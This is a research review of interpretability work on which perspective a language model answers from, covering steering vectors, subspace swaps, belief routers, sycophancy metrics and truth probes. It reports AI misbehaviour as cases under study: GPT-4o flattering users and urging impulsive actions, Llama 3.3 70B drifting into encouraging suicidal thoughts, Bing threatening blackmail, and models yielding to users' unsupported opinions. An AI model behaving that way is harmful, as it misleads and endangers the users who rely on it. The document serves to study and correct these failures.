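# Steering the perspective a language model answers from

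## The question, and the difference between a frame and its content

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text reports what people think, so a capable model can answer the same question according to the facts, as a particular character would, or in line with what the user seems to believe. Chatbots sometimes answer from the wrong perspective, agreeing with a user's mistake or slipping out of the character their developers trained them to keep. Most attempts to correct these faults push the model toward true statements or away from bad habits. The question is whether changing only the perspective the model answers from works with fewer side effects.

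Suppose a user writes, "I think water is an element; is it?" and the model agrees, even though it correctly says that water is a compound when nobody has offered an opinion. There are at least three ways to stop this: change the model's internal state so that "compound" becomes the likelier answer, push the model away from flattery in general, or get it to answer from its own view of water instead of the user's.

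All three approaches could fix the water question, but they can give different answers to "I think iron is an element; is it?", where the user is right. The push toward "compound" produces an error. The push away from flattery may also produce one, depending on how much ordinary agreement it suppresses. Answering from the model's own view gives "yes", because iron is an element on that view too. This is the advantage of the third approach, but it still gives wrong answers when the model's own view is wrong.

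The terms "frame" and "value" come from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The paper's standard example is a cup that Anna believes is blue but is really red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked for the fact. A **frame** is the perspective from which a question is answered. Steele and colleagues mostly need two frames, a character's belief and reality. Chatbots require more: reality as the model represents it, the model's default character, a persona it plays, and the user's belief. A **value** is the content that belongs to a frame, such as "blue" for Anna (never a moral value). In the water case, "element" is the value under the user's frame and "compound" is the value under the model's.

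A **frame-level intervention** changes which frame the model reads its answer from without changing the stored values. A **content-level intervention**, also called value-level, changes a stored value or pushes toward a particular answer. **Trait steering** pushes toward or away from a manner of behaving, such as flattery. It lies somewhere between the other two because it neither favours a particular answer nor selects a perspective. This report uses these categories to compare experiments that were mostly designed with other distinctions in mind, and many interventions don't fit neatly into one category. For example, telling a model to answer as a sceptic changes the character, but sceptics also disagree a lot, which is a trait, and on a yes-or-no question a habit of disagreeing comes close to a fixed answer.

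A model may represent frame and value separately. In short template sentences about colours, Steele and colleagues found one small part of the internal state that holds the colour (a "value slot") and another that selects whose colour the answer reports (a "router"). It is much less clear whether such a clean separation exists in a real conversation with an opinionated user.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

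A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the **activation**. The layers also share a running total, called the **residual stream**. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Since later layers depend on this total, it is a natural place to observe the model's computation and to change it.

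To look for a property in a model's activations, researchers train a simple classifier called a **probe**. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave a model simple yes-or-no questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at that one-word reply. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which looks for the weighted sum of the recorded numbers that best separates factual replies from non-factual ones. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

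For interfering, the usual tool is a **steering vector**, a fixed direction that researchers add to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. A common recipe for v is the difference of means. Collect activations from responses that show some property and from responses that don't, average each set, and subtract:

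v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two flattering replies have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two blunt ones have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so v = (3, −1). If the model is about to produce a reply with activation (4, 1), steering with α = −1 gives (4, 1) − (3, −1) = (1, 2), the same activation as one of the blunt replies.

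The same v can serve as a rough probe. An activation's score is the sum of the products of its entries with the matching entries of v. The flattering mean scores 10 and the blunt mean scores 0, so one might call anything above 5 flattering. The reply in the example scores 11 before steering and 1 after.

The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the blunt replies were also shorter, and the second number tracks length, this v changes length as well as flattery. The kind of intervention therefore depends on what went into the two sets. Contrasting replies that assert a fact with replies that deny it gives something close to a content-level vector. Contrasting flattering replies with blunt ones gives a trait vector, and the "persona vectors" in the literature are mostly of this sort despite the name. Contrasting replies in one character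 with replies in another comes closer to a change of frame, but characters also differ in their opinions and manners, so the vector seldom changes the frame alone.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named this line of work in *Representation Engineering*. Their main experiments used LLaMA-2-era models, which are now old, and they credited earlier researchers with adding difference vectors to activations. But their division of the field into reading and control is still used. For reading, they preferred to pair similar inputs, take the difference within each pair, and find the main direction along which those differences vary; they gave the difference of means as an alternative. For control, they listed the addition above, which they wrote as R′ = R ± v with an optional coefficient for strength, and projection, which removes the part of the activation that lies along v.

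A direction that is good for reading a property may be no good for controlling it, so Zou and colleagues wanted more than a correlation. They tested whether adding the direction produces the behaviour, whether removing it stops the behaviour, and whether putting it back restores the behaviour. Much of the later evidence comes only from the first test.

They also distinguished truthfulness from honesty, a distinction close to the one between value and frame. A truthful model avoids asserting what is false, while an honest model asserts what it thinks is true. A model that represents water as an element, and says so, is honest but not truthful, because its value is wrong. A model that represents water as a compound but agrees with a user who calls it an element is not honest, and on a frame account it has read its answer from the wrong frame.

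### Why a model would have frames at all

Predicting text well requires keeping track of who thinks what. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story completed by a version of Claude that had not yet been trained as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for months. To continue it sensibly, a model must keep what Linda believes separate from what is true. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already described the chatbot itself as one more character. An opening text sketches a helpful assistant, the model continues as such an assistant would, and the role changes as the conversation adds to the sketch or overwrites it. They held that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" underneath. *The Persona Selection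 Model* makes this idea more exact. In its account, the first phase of training teaches a distribution over possible personas, and later training acts as evidence about which of them the assistant is, so an example of a helpful reply makes helpful personas more probable. The result is still a distribution, which the text of each conversation narrows further. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite models' behaviour, the odd ways training generalises, and research on models' internals, including persona vectors for traits and an "Assistant Axis" that measures how far a model is operating as its default character. They leave open how complete the account is, and in particular whether anything besides the personas steers what an assistant does.

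If a language model only ever answers as some character, "the model's own view" might mean only what the default assistant would say about water. In that case, the first two frames on the list above are the same. They are still worth separating because a model could keep track of the facts while playing a character who denies them, and probes can test whether it does.

### Sycophancy and role-play drift

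**Sycophancy** is agreement with the user that the model would not give had the user not stated the opinion. The definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned that comparison into a measurement. They put the same question to a model twice, once with the user leaning toward an answer and once with the user leaning away from it. For a yes-or-no question, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

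S = log₁₀ [ P(yes, when the user suggests yes) / P(yes, when the user suggests no) ]

A model that says yes 80 percent of the time in the first case and 40 percent in the second has S = log₁₀ 2, about 0.3. S is zero when the user's leaning makes no difference. The measure doesn't require an answer key, so it works on contested questions as well as factual ones. It also handles the iron example correctly, since agreeing with the user there is not sycophantic if the model would have said the same to anyone.

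Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, use a different definition, under which a response is sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the response moved toward it, and the move reduced accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Warmth, genuine agreement and a change of mind on new evidence don't count. The third condition requires human judgement, which the score S avoids, but it catches things like groundless praise, which no yes-or-no question will reveal.

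The best-known case is of that kind. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Much of this behaviour is a matter of manner, and reading an answer from the user's frame doesn't obviously explain it. That explanation fits agreement about water much better.

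**Role-play drift**, or persona drift, happens when a model gradually moves away from the character it is supposed to keep. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) records an example in a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and a simulated user in emotional distress. Over the conversation, the model's activations moved away from those typical of its default character, and by the end it was encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts.

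Drift and sycophancy can occur together, as they perhaps did there, but they are different problems. A model can agree with everything the user says while otherwise keeping its usual assistant character. It can also drift into a disagreeable character. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail, which Shanahan and colleagues explained as role-play in which the model had switched characters. So evidence that a method prevents drift is not evidence that it reduces sycophancy.

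### What "cleaner" would mean

One intervention is cleaner than another if it does better on these tests:

1. The unwanted behaviour falls.
2. The intervention injects no foreign content.
3. Correct agreement and warranted updating survive.
4. General ability survives.
5. The effect holds across topics, languages and conversation lengths.

On the first test, the behaviour should fall to zero but not below it, because a model that routinely contradicts users is still letting their opinions decide its answers. When Bhalla and Gligorić had models reason through what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, scores for most models dropped to near zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 had tended to contradict the user beforehand and still did afterwards, with S at about −0.37 when the user sounded certain. On the log scale, that means it said yes less than half as often when the user suggested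 yes as when the user suggested no.

The second test uses the iron question again, because a vector that carries "compound" will also introduce it where it doesn't belong. This is easy to check with colours. Steele and colleagues copied the frame-selecting part of the state from one sentence into another, and the answer switched between the receiving sentence's two colours without picking up the donor's colour. Content is seldom so easy to trace in ordinary conversations, which is a large part of why the evidence on sycophancy is messier.

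The third test, probably the hardest, is **warranted updating**, which means changing an answer because the conversation supplied good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares two short exchanges. In one, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then switches to poet when the user says only that this doesn't seem right. In the other, a model credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then switches to Max Bruch when the user supplies a reference note about Bruch. A method that only makes the model keep its original answers would prevent the second, desirable change as well as the first, faulty one.

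That happens in practice. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it gave way fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it accepted good evidence fell by about 50 points. The same kind of training improved both rates on questions about obscure people and things, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But it appeared often enough, across models and methods, that a drop in sycophancy reported on its own is weak evidence that a model has improved.

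Comparisons between current models suggest the same thing. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, counted how often models switched to an answer that the user endorsed, over a mix of questions where switching would do harm and questions where it would help. Claude Opus 5 switched 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78 percent. When a source described as trustworthy endorsed the answer, Opus still switched only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet, so much of Opus's apparent resistance to flattery may be a general tendency not to change its answer.

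Shapira and colleagues also argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. That seems right, because good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer and an unsupported hunch is sometimes true. But most tests, including those of Ma and colleagues, score updating against an answer key because that is much easier.

If "answer from your own view" means the view the model had before the conversation began, a frame-level intervention passes the first test but fails the third. The model has to update its view based on the user's evidence but not the user's bare opinion, and users often give both in the same sentence.

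General ability is simpler to check, usually with standard benchmarks or questions that involve no user opinion. It sometimes declines. In the fact-checking experiment just described, accuracy on plain questions, without pushback, dropped by 7.1 points.

The fifth test requires experiment, because a vector built from chemistry questions in English might do nothing for a question about tenancy law in Turkish. Conversation length is a particular concern. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that repeated the same false statement to seven models within a conversation. They affirmed it in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of responses, depending on the model, and some went back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different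 points in a conversation, so a vector that works well on the first turn may not work on the tenth.

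## Experiments inside the model: where a belief is kept apart from the fact

A frame-level intervention can, at least in principle, change whose view a model represents without changing the view itself, but only if the model stores the two separately. A model that has read "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" might instead store two facts, blue-for-Anna and red-in-reality, with the perspective built into each. An intervention then couldn't change the perspective of the model's answers without also changing their content.

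In two papers from July 2026, Steele and colleagues investigated which of these happens. The items in the paper on belief are mostly variations on the cup. Each gives an object a believed colour and a real colour, in random order, and ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is", or just "The cup is". The model's next word is its answer. Because the order is random, repeating the latest colour works only half the time. Models usually complete "The cup is" with the real colour, so reality is their default frame.

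Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, couldn't do this reliably. Larger models could, although the versions without chat training first needed a few worked examples, worded differently from the test items to prevent copying. Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B then gave the right colour for 90 to 100 percent of both belief and reality questions.

### Earlier evidence that a model represents both

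Researchers already knew that a model's activations contain information about both the facts and a character's beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Each story was followed by a statement, such as one about what the pitcher contains. The researchers trained probes on the activations of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Mistral-7B. The probes had to tell whether the statement was true and whether the character would believe it. Probes on many heads could identify the fact. Probes on most heads could not identify the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80 percent accuracy.

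Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads. On stories where the character is mistaken, steering toward "true for the character" did not help (accuracy went from 33 to 30 percent), but steering toward "true for the character, false in fact" raised accuracy to 66 percent. The second direction also lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 percent on stories where the character knows the facts. On DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised accuracy from 47 to 74 percent on the mistaken-character stories and lowered it from 73 to 63 percent on the others. The share of stories that DeepSeek got right in both versions only rose from 37 to 38 percent, so the vector seems mostly to have replaced one kind of error with another in that model. This is not very surprising, since the vector pushes the model toward treating the character's belief as false, even in stories where it is true.

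### Distributed Alignment Search

Steele and colleagues needed a more selective way to change an activation. They used Distributed Alignment Search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It builds on a simpler experiment: run the model on a receiving item and on a donor item, copy the donor's activation at one token into the receiving run, and see how the answer changes. Copying the whole activation brings over everything the donor had at that point. Distributed Alignment Search copies only part of it:

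h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_donor − h)

Here h is the receiving activation and h_donor is the donor's. The columns of the matrix R are a few directions of length one, all perpendicular to one another. The number of directions is the **rank**, and the space they span is a **subspace**. Multiplying by Rᵀ gives the difference between the two activations along each direction, and multiplying by R turns those differences back into a change in the activation. After the swap, h′ matches the donor along the chosen directions and the receiver along every direction perpendicular to them.

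For instance, suppose the swap uses only one direction, (0.6, 0.8), and that the receiving activation is (1, 2) and the donor is (6, 2). The difference between them is (5, 0), whose component along the chosen direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The swap therefore adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to the receiving activation, giving (2.8, 4.4). The result has the same component along (0.6, 0.8) as the donor, 5.2, and its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) remains 0.4. The swap adds the amount needed to match the donor along the chosen direction, whereas the steering vectors of the previous section add the same amount to every activation.

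The search for R goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token and a rank.
2. Pair receiving items with donor items, and write down the answer that each swap should produce if the hypothesis is right.
3. Start with arbitrary directions, perform the swap and let the model finish its run.
4. Adjust R slightly so that the predicted answer becomes more probable, leaving the model's own weights fixed.
5. Repeat, then test R on items that played no part in the search.

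R's advantage is that it can find a concept spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Swapping a learned subspace produced the predicted answer in up to 100 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for the best swap of whole neurons.

The disadvantage is that the search in step 4 rewards R for producing the predicted answer, so R's success at this is weak evidence that the model works as the hypothesis says. R's effect on answers to questions outside its training is more informative.

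### The value slot

Steele and colleagues trained a subspace for the value slot on belief questions, so that copying it from an item where the believed colour is red into one where it is blue would make the model answer "red" about the belief. They then used the same subspace, without retraining, on reality questions. If the model stored "Anna believes it is blue" as a single fact, the subspace that controls Anna's believed colour should have had little effect on the model's answers about the real colour.

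The subspace trained on belief questions moved reality answers nearly as far as belief answers. Steele and colleagues report that the effect was 87 to 95 percent of the subspace's own range, depending on the model, while a random subspace reached 3 percent. A subspace trained on reality questions moved belief answers about as well. The finding held at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through a 7-billion-parameter model, and with materials in place of colours.

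The slot also holds beliefs that the text doesn't state. In some items, the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw. For example, Anna watched Ben paint the cup blue but missed the later coat of red. On the models without chat training, a subspace trained on either stated or inferred beliefs also moved the other kind, with 74 to 97 percent of the effect it had on the kind it was trained on. On the chat-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 47 percent. The two kinds depend on different evidence, since changing whom the observer could see flipped the inferred belief in 99 percent of cases on Qwen2.5-7B and never changed a stated one. The overlap in where the model holds them matters for chatbots because users both state and imply their opinions.

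The stored colour does have a label, but it lies outside the subspace that controls the answer. An ordinary probe trained on the activation at the colour word distinguished belief clauses from reality clauses perfectly in layers 1 to 28 of the chat-trained Qwen2.5-7B. The label's absence from the controlling subspace is perhaps not very surprising, since a model has to represent "blue" somehow and has no obvious need for a separate format for each believer. But it leaves open where the model chooses between the two colours.

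### The routers

Steele and colleagues found the choice at the last token of the question. They used donors with a different object and colour. Suppose the receiving item is about the usual cup, which Anna believes is blue but is really red, and has the bare ending "The cup is", which the model would complete with "red". The donor might be a text in which somebody believes that a hat is green. The answer should become "green" if the swap copies content, stay "red" if it copies nothing relevant, and become "blue", a colour that the donor doesn't contain, if it copies only the instruction to answer from a belief.

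The answer became "blue" in 100 percent of cases. Donors about reality did the reverse, changing belief answers to the receiving item's real colour, also in 100 percent of cases. The probability was about 0.99 for the expected colour and under 0.08 for the donor's colour.

The mismatch of colours is the decisive control because it lets the experiment distinguish a change of frame from a change of value. If the hat had also been blue, an answer of "blue" might only have meant that the hat's colour had been carried over into the cup's sentence. Most steering experiments on sycophancy can't make this distinction. If a vector makes a model say "compound" instead of "element", it may have switched the model to its own view of water, or it may just have made the word "compound" more likely.

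The models have one router for belief and another for reality, and neither works well in place of the other. The limit set before the experiment on Mistral and OLMo was that a router applied to the wrong frame should have less than 0.30 of the right router's effect. All the models stayed under that limit.

| Model | Slot: effect on the other frame's answers | Router: switches to its own frame | Router: largest effect on the wrong frame |
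|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Another experiment removed a router from an otherwise undisturbed run, the second of the three tests that Zou and colleagues proposed. On OLMo-2-7B, correct answers fell from 96 percent to zero on belief questions and from 100 to 2 percent on reality questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, they fell from 60 percent to zero on belief questions and from 77 to 2 percent on reality questions. In both cases the answers moved toward the colour of the competing frame. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the router for the other kind of question, made little difference.

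A router trained on the word "believes" also worked on "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't just a detector for one verb. It does about as well as an intervention can on the previous section's tests, because it changes the perspective without adding foreign content.

### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) extended the work to other contexts, including paintings, dreams, films, the past, hypotheticals and reported speech. In a typical item, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, which each have about 3 billion parameters.

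They trained a subspace to control one type of frame, such as the hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to the others. They scored the result with a transfer index:

index = (switch rate on other types − random rate) / (switch rate on its own type − random rate)

A score of 0 means a subspace works no better on other types than a random subspace does, and 1 means it works as well on them as on the type it was trained for. For instance, if a subspace always works on its own type and works 83 percent of the time on others, while a random subspace works 37 percent of the time, the score is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73. Qwen averaged 0.73, Falcon3 0.71 and Pythia 0.89. The threshold for a shared mechanism was set in advance at 0.7. All three averages pass, but some individual runs on Qwen and Falcon3 scored slightly below it. A subspace trained on the past also controlled sentences about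 the future 81 to 90 percent of the time. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred worst on all three models.

Frames inside frames gave a different result. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" describes a past belief, which can differ from what Alice believes now. In the chat-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, the past and present beliefs shared a value slot, with 0.90 transfer against a random rate of 0.03. But each had its own router, and neither router had any effect on the other's question. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B also had separate routers. The same pattern appeared for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting that somebody has a belief about. The paper on belief adds a belief about another person's belief, although each half of that result comes from a single model.

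They describe the model as creating a new router for each nested frame. This may be slightly too strong, because they trained each router to tell the nested frame from the simpler one, which favors finding whatever differs between the two. They leave open whether the new router is built from parts, such as "past" plus "belief". Models failed altogether on one construction. When told that somebody "might believe" one thing and does believe another, models often answered with the actual belief, as if the possible belief had no frame of its own.

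Belief and reality have separate routers, yet one subspace is used for belief, the past and the hypothetical. Steele and colleagues reconcile these results by pointing out that the separation is between a special frame and the default one, reality, while the sharing is among special frames. It is an open question whether two special frames also have separate routers when they sit side by side rather than one inside the other.

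### Hand-built directions failed

Steele and colleagues also tried the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between the mean activations for the painting's colour and for the real one. On Qwen2.5-3B, adding this vector switched the answer 48 percent of the time. Random directions of the same length switched it between 16 and 58 percent of the time, so the 48 percent is not good evidence of even partial success.

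They also used the difference of means as the single direction in a swap, which makes it directly comparable with a learned subspace:

| Part of the donor's activation swapped in | Answers that switched to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| The difference of means | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

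The first two rows show identical figures by coincidence in one run. Across three runs, random directions averaged 56 percent and the difference of means averaged 59 percent, which is still no real difference. Random directions score this high because almost any direction carries over some of the painting donor's colour, so learned subspaces have to beat the random-direction score rather than zero. In a separate check with mismatched colours, the learned subspace switched the answer to the receiving item's own painted colour, but up to 13 percent of the donor's colour still came through, making it slightly less clean than the belief routers.

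This result raises a doubt about the broader literature, since most persona and role vectors are hand-built. We can't assume that a vector made by subtracting one character's average activation from another's will switch the frame. Such vectors may still work for their intended purposes. A manner such as flattery may well lie along a simple average direction even if the choice of frame doesn't, and the result covers only one kind of choice on three small models.

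The experiment also shows that a single random direction is a poor control. With the same procedure at the same layer, three random directions gave switch rates from 2 to 57 percent, so a study that compares its steering vector with only one could reach very different conclusions depending on which one it used.

### What the model reports and what it reasons with

Changing an answer doesn't necessarily change what the model does next. Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They then trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the recipient it names.

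On Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on the subspace for the reported colour always changed the colour and never the recipient. In effect, the model would say that a blue cup was red and still send it to Anna. Intervening on the subspace for the recipient always changed the recipient, but it also changed the colour 32 percent of the time. The two were less separate on Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49 percent of cases. Pythia couldn't apply the rule even without an intervention.

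This result is preliminary because the items had only one frame and each figure comes from a single training run on a single rule. If it holds more generally, any method that corrects what a model says could leave its later reasoning uncorrected. For example, a model steered to tell a student that water is a compound might solve the rest of the homework as though water were an element. Most sycophancy tests would miss this because they score only the stated answer.

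### Could the subspaces be a mere fit?

The main objection to work of this kind is that a sufficiently flexible search will find what researchers are looking for whether or not the model uses it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any neural network if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also built such maps for the task of completing sentences about two people with the right name. The maps reached 100 percent accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, but failed when tested on names that weren't in the maps' training data.

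Steele and colleagues reply that their map is simple. It is a small set of straight directions, and the proof doesn't cover maps restricted in this way. They also compare each effect with that of random subspaces. They base their case on the removal experiment and on results that the search didn't aim for, such as when a subspace trained on belief changes the model's answers about reality.

Most of this is convincing, but restricting the map only reduces the problem. Geiger and colleagues tried their method, which uses straight directions, on networks with random weights. It couldn't control small networks, but it gained some control once the hidden layer was far larger than the input, presumably because there was more random structure to search through. Sutter and colleagues found that straight maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. The best reply is probably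 the one about "reckons" and "is convinced", since it resembles the test with new names that the complicated maps failed.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) identified a problem that makes the removal experiment weaker evidence than it looks. A network with three units illustrates the problem. The first unit equals the input but has no connection to the output. The second feeds the output with weight 2 but is zero on every input. The third equals the input and feeds the output with weight 1, so it alone determines the output. An input of 1 gives units (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 3 gives units (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3.

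Swapping only along the diagonal between the first two units changes the receiving state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The swap reproduces the donor's answer through a unit the network never uses. Removing the same diagonal from an undisturbed run gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0. A direction can therefore pass both the swap test and the removal test without being part of the normal computation.

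One way to check for this illusion is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and see whether the effect survives. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. In one known case of the illusion, swapping a single direction cut a model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but swapping the entire component that contained it changed the preference by only 8 percent. Steele and colleagues compare their routers with random subspaces and with each other, but not with a swap of the whole state.

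### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) also ran whole-state swaps, in a related experiment on much larger models. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, they studied Llama-3-70B using stories in which, for example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. They asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds.

On their account, the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance as it reads. Next to each drink, it keeps a copy of the numbers of the character and object that go with it. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model looks back for the drink with matching numbers and retrieves that drink's own number. It then uses this number as a pointer to look back again and fetch the word "coffee". If the text says that one character can see the other, a further lookback brings in what the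 observed character did. According to Steele and colleagues, an inferred belief also gets into the value slot this way.

To test the account, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story that reversed the order and changed the drinks, so that Carla came first and had tea. They copied the entire activation at the last token before the answer into the receiving story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then the donor's activation contained the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this answer because the donor's pointer meant "the first drink", and the first drink in the receiving story was beer.

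As with the mismatched colours, the swap changes where the model retrieves information from but not the stored contents. Because the experiment uses the whole activation, the objection about fitted subspaces doesn't apply. The authors found supporting results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

The pointer picks out one drink among several, whereas a router selects between a belief and reality, so the pointer is not quite a frame. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be close to the pointer, but they haven't traced it through the attention heads, as testing this would require. The lookback study therefore supports the general idea that models separate selection from content, but provides less evidence about belief and reality in particular.

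### From cups to conversations

The most troubling result for practical use is a failed control. Steele and colleagues inserted a belief donor into questions that already asked for a belief, which should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of the Qwen models' answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, only three of five training runs passed once they counted this control. On Mistral the control was uninformative, because the learned swap preserved 67 percent of answers and a random one preserved 63 percent. Steele and colleagues blame the donor texts, which seem to produce slightly unnatural activations for such questions. Unnatural activations are a known hazard of these methods and the subject of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

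They treat the failure as minor, which may be fair given that their purpose is to locate a mechanism. But it is central for someone who wants to steer a chatbot. A chatbot already answers most questions from the right frame, so an intervention that is always on would mostly act on answers that need no correction.

The evidence is also narrow. The items are template sentences with a handful of colours and names. Nearly all the experiments inside the models used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with a few checks at 24 billion. The evidence for transfer between types of frame comes from the smallest of these, including Qwen2.5-3B, which the paper on belief found unable to hold a belief reliably against a conflicting fact. Larger models answer such questions correctly, but that doesn't show they use the same mechanism.

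Long conversations may also be a problem. In the 3-billion-parameter models, Steele and colleagues found that a later mention of an object carried only slightly more information about that object's colours than about another object's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. They conclude that the model rereads a value from the earlier text when it needs it. A long conversation has much more text to reread, and nobody has tested whether a router still works in one.

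Neither paper tests sycophancy or an adopted persona. Anna is a third person whose belief the text reports, and the model is under no pressure to agree with her. A user who writes "I think water is an element; is it?" is asking about reality, so if the model agrees, the explanation in terms of frames must be that it read the user's belief when asked for the fact. The model would then at least be confusing a special frame with the default one, and separate routers exist for that kind of pair. A model that plays a character while talking to an opinionated user has two special frames in use at once, which the experiments don't cover. If the persona and the user's belief share a router, pushing the model away from the user's belief could also push it out of character.

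## Probe studies: what a model represents as true while it plays a role

When a language model plays Aristotle, it may assert that the Sun orbits the Earth. It might still represent that claim as false, much as the models in the cup experiments kept the real colour available while answering about Anna's belief. Or the role might change what the model represents as true, so that a later instruction would have no contrary fact to recover. Frame-level interventions depend on the first possibility, because switching a model back to its own view only helps if the model still represents that view.

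Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation can reverse a model's representation of which answers are factual. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) seems to disagree, finding that most role-play leaves such representations nearly unchanged. Both studies used truth probes, whose scores are easy to misinterpret.

### What a truth probe measures

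Researchers train a truth probe on statements they know to be true or false. With fitted weights w and a constant b, it turns an activation h into a score and a probability:

score = w · h + b

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 percent, and a score of 2 to about 88 percent. The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores the false statement higher in most pairs falls below 0.5.

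A high AUROC doesn't establish that the probe measures truth, because the probe could score as high by detecting any property that accompanies truth in the training statements. True statements tend to be plausible, to fit the surrounding text, and to be what a chatbot is supposed to say. Role-play separates these properties from truth and from one another, and so does a document with a mistake in it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that a model that repeats such a mistake is faithful to its context but factually wrong.

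Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between kinds of truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another. Nearly all of them failed on sycophancy, where the model had changed its answer to match a supposedly expert user's, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on sycophantic answers scored above 0.95 on other sycophantic answers, so the information was present, but the ordinary truth probes used directions that missed it.

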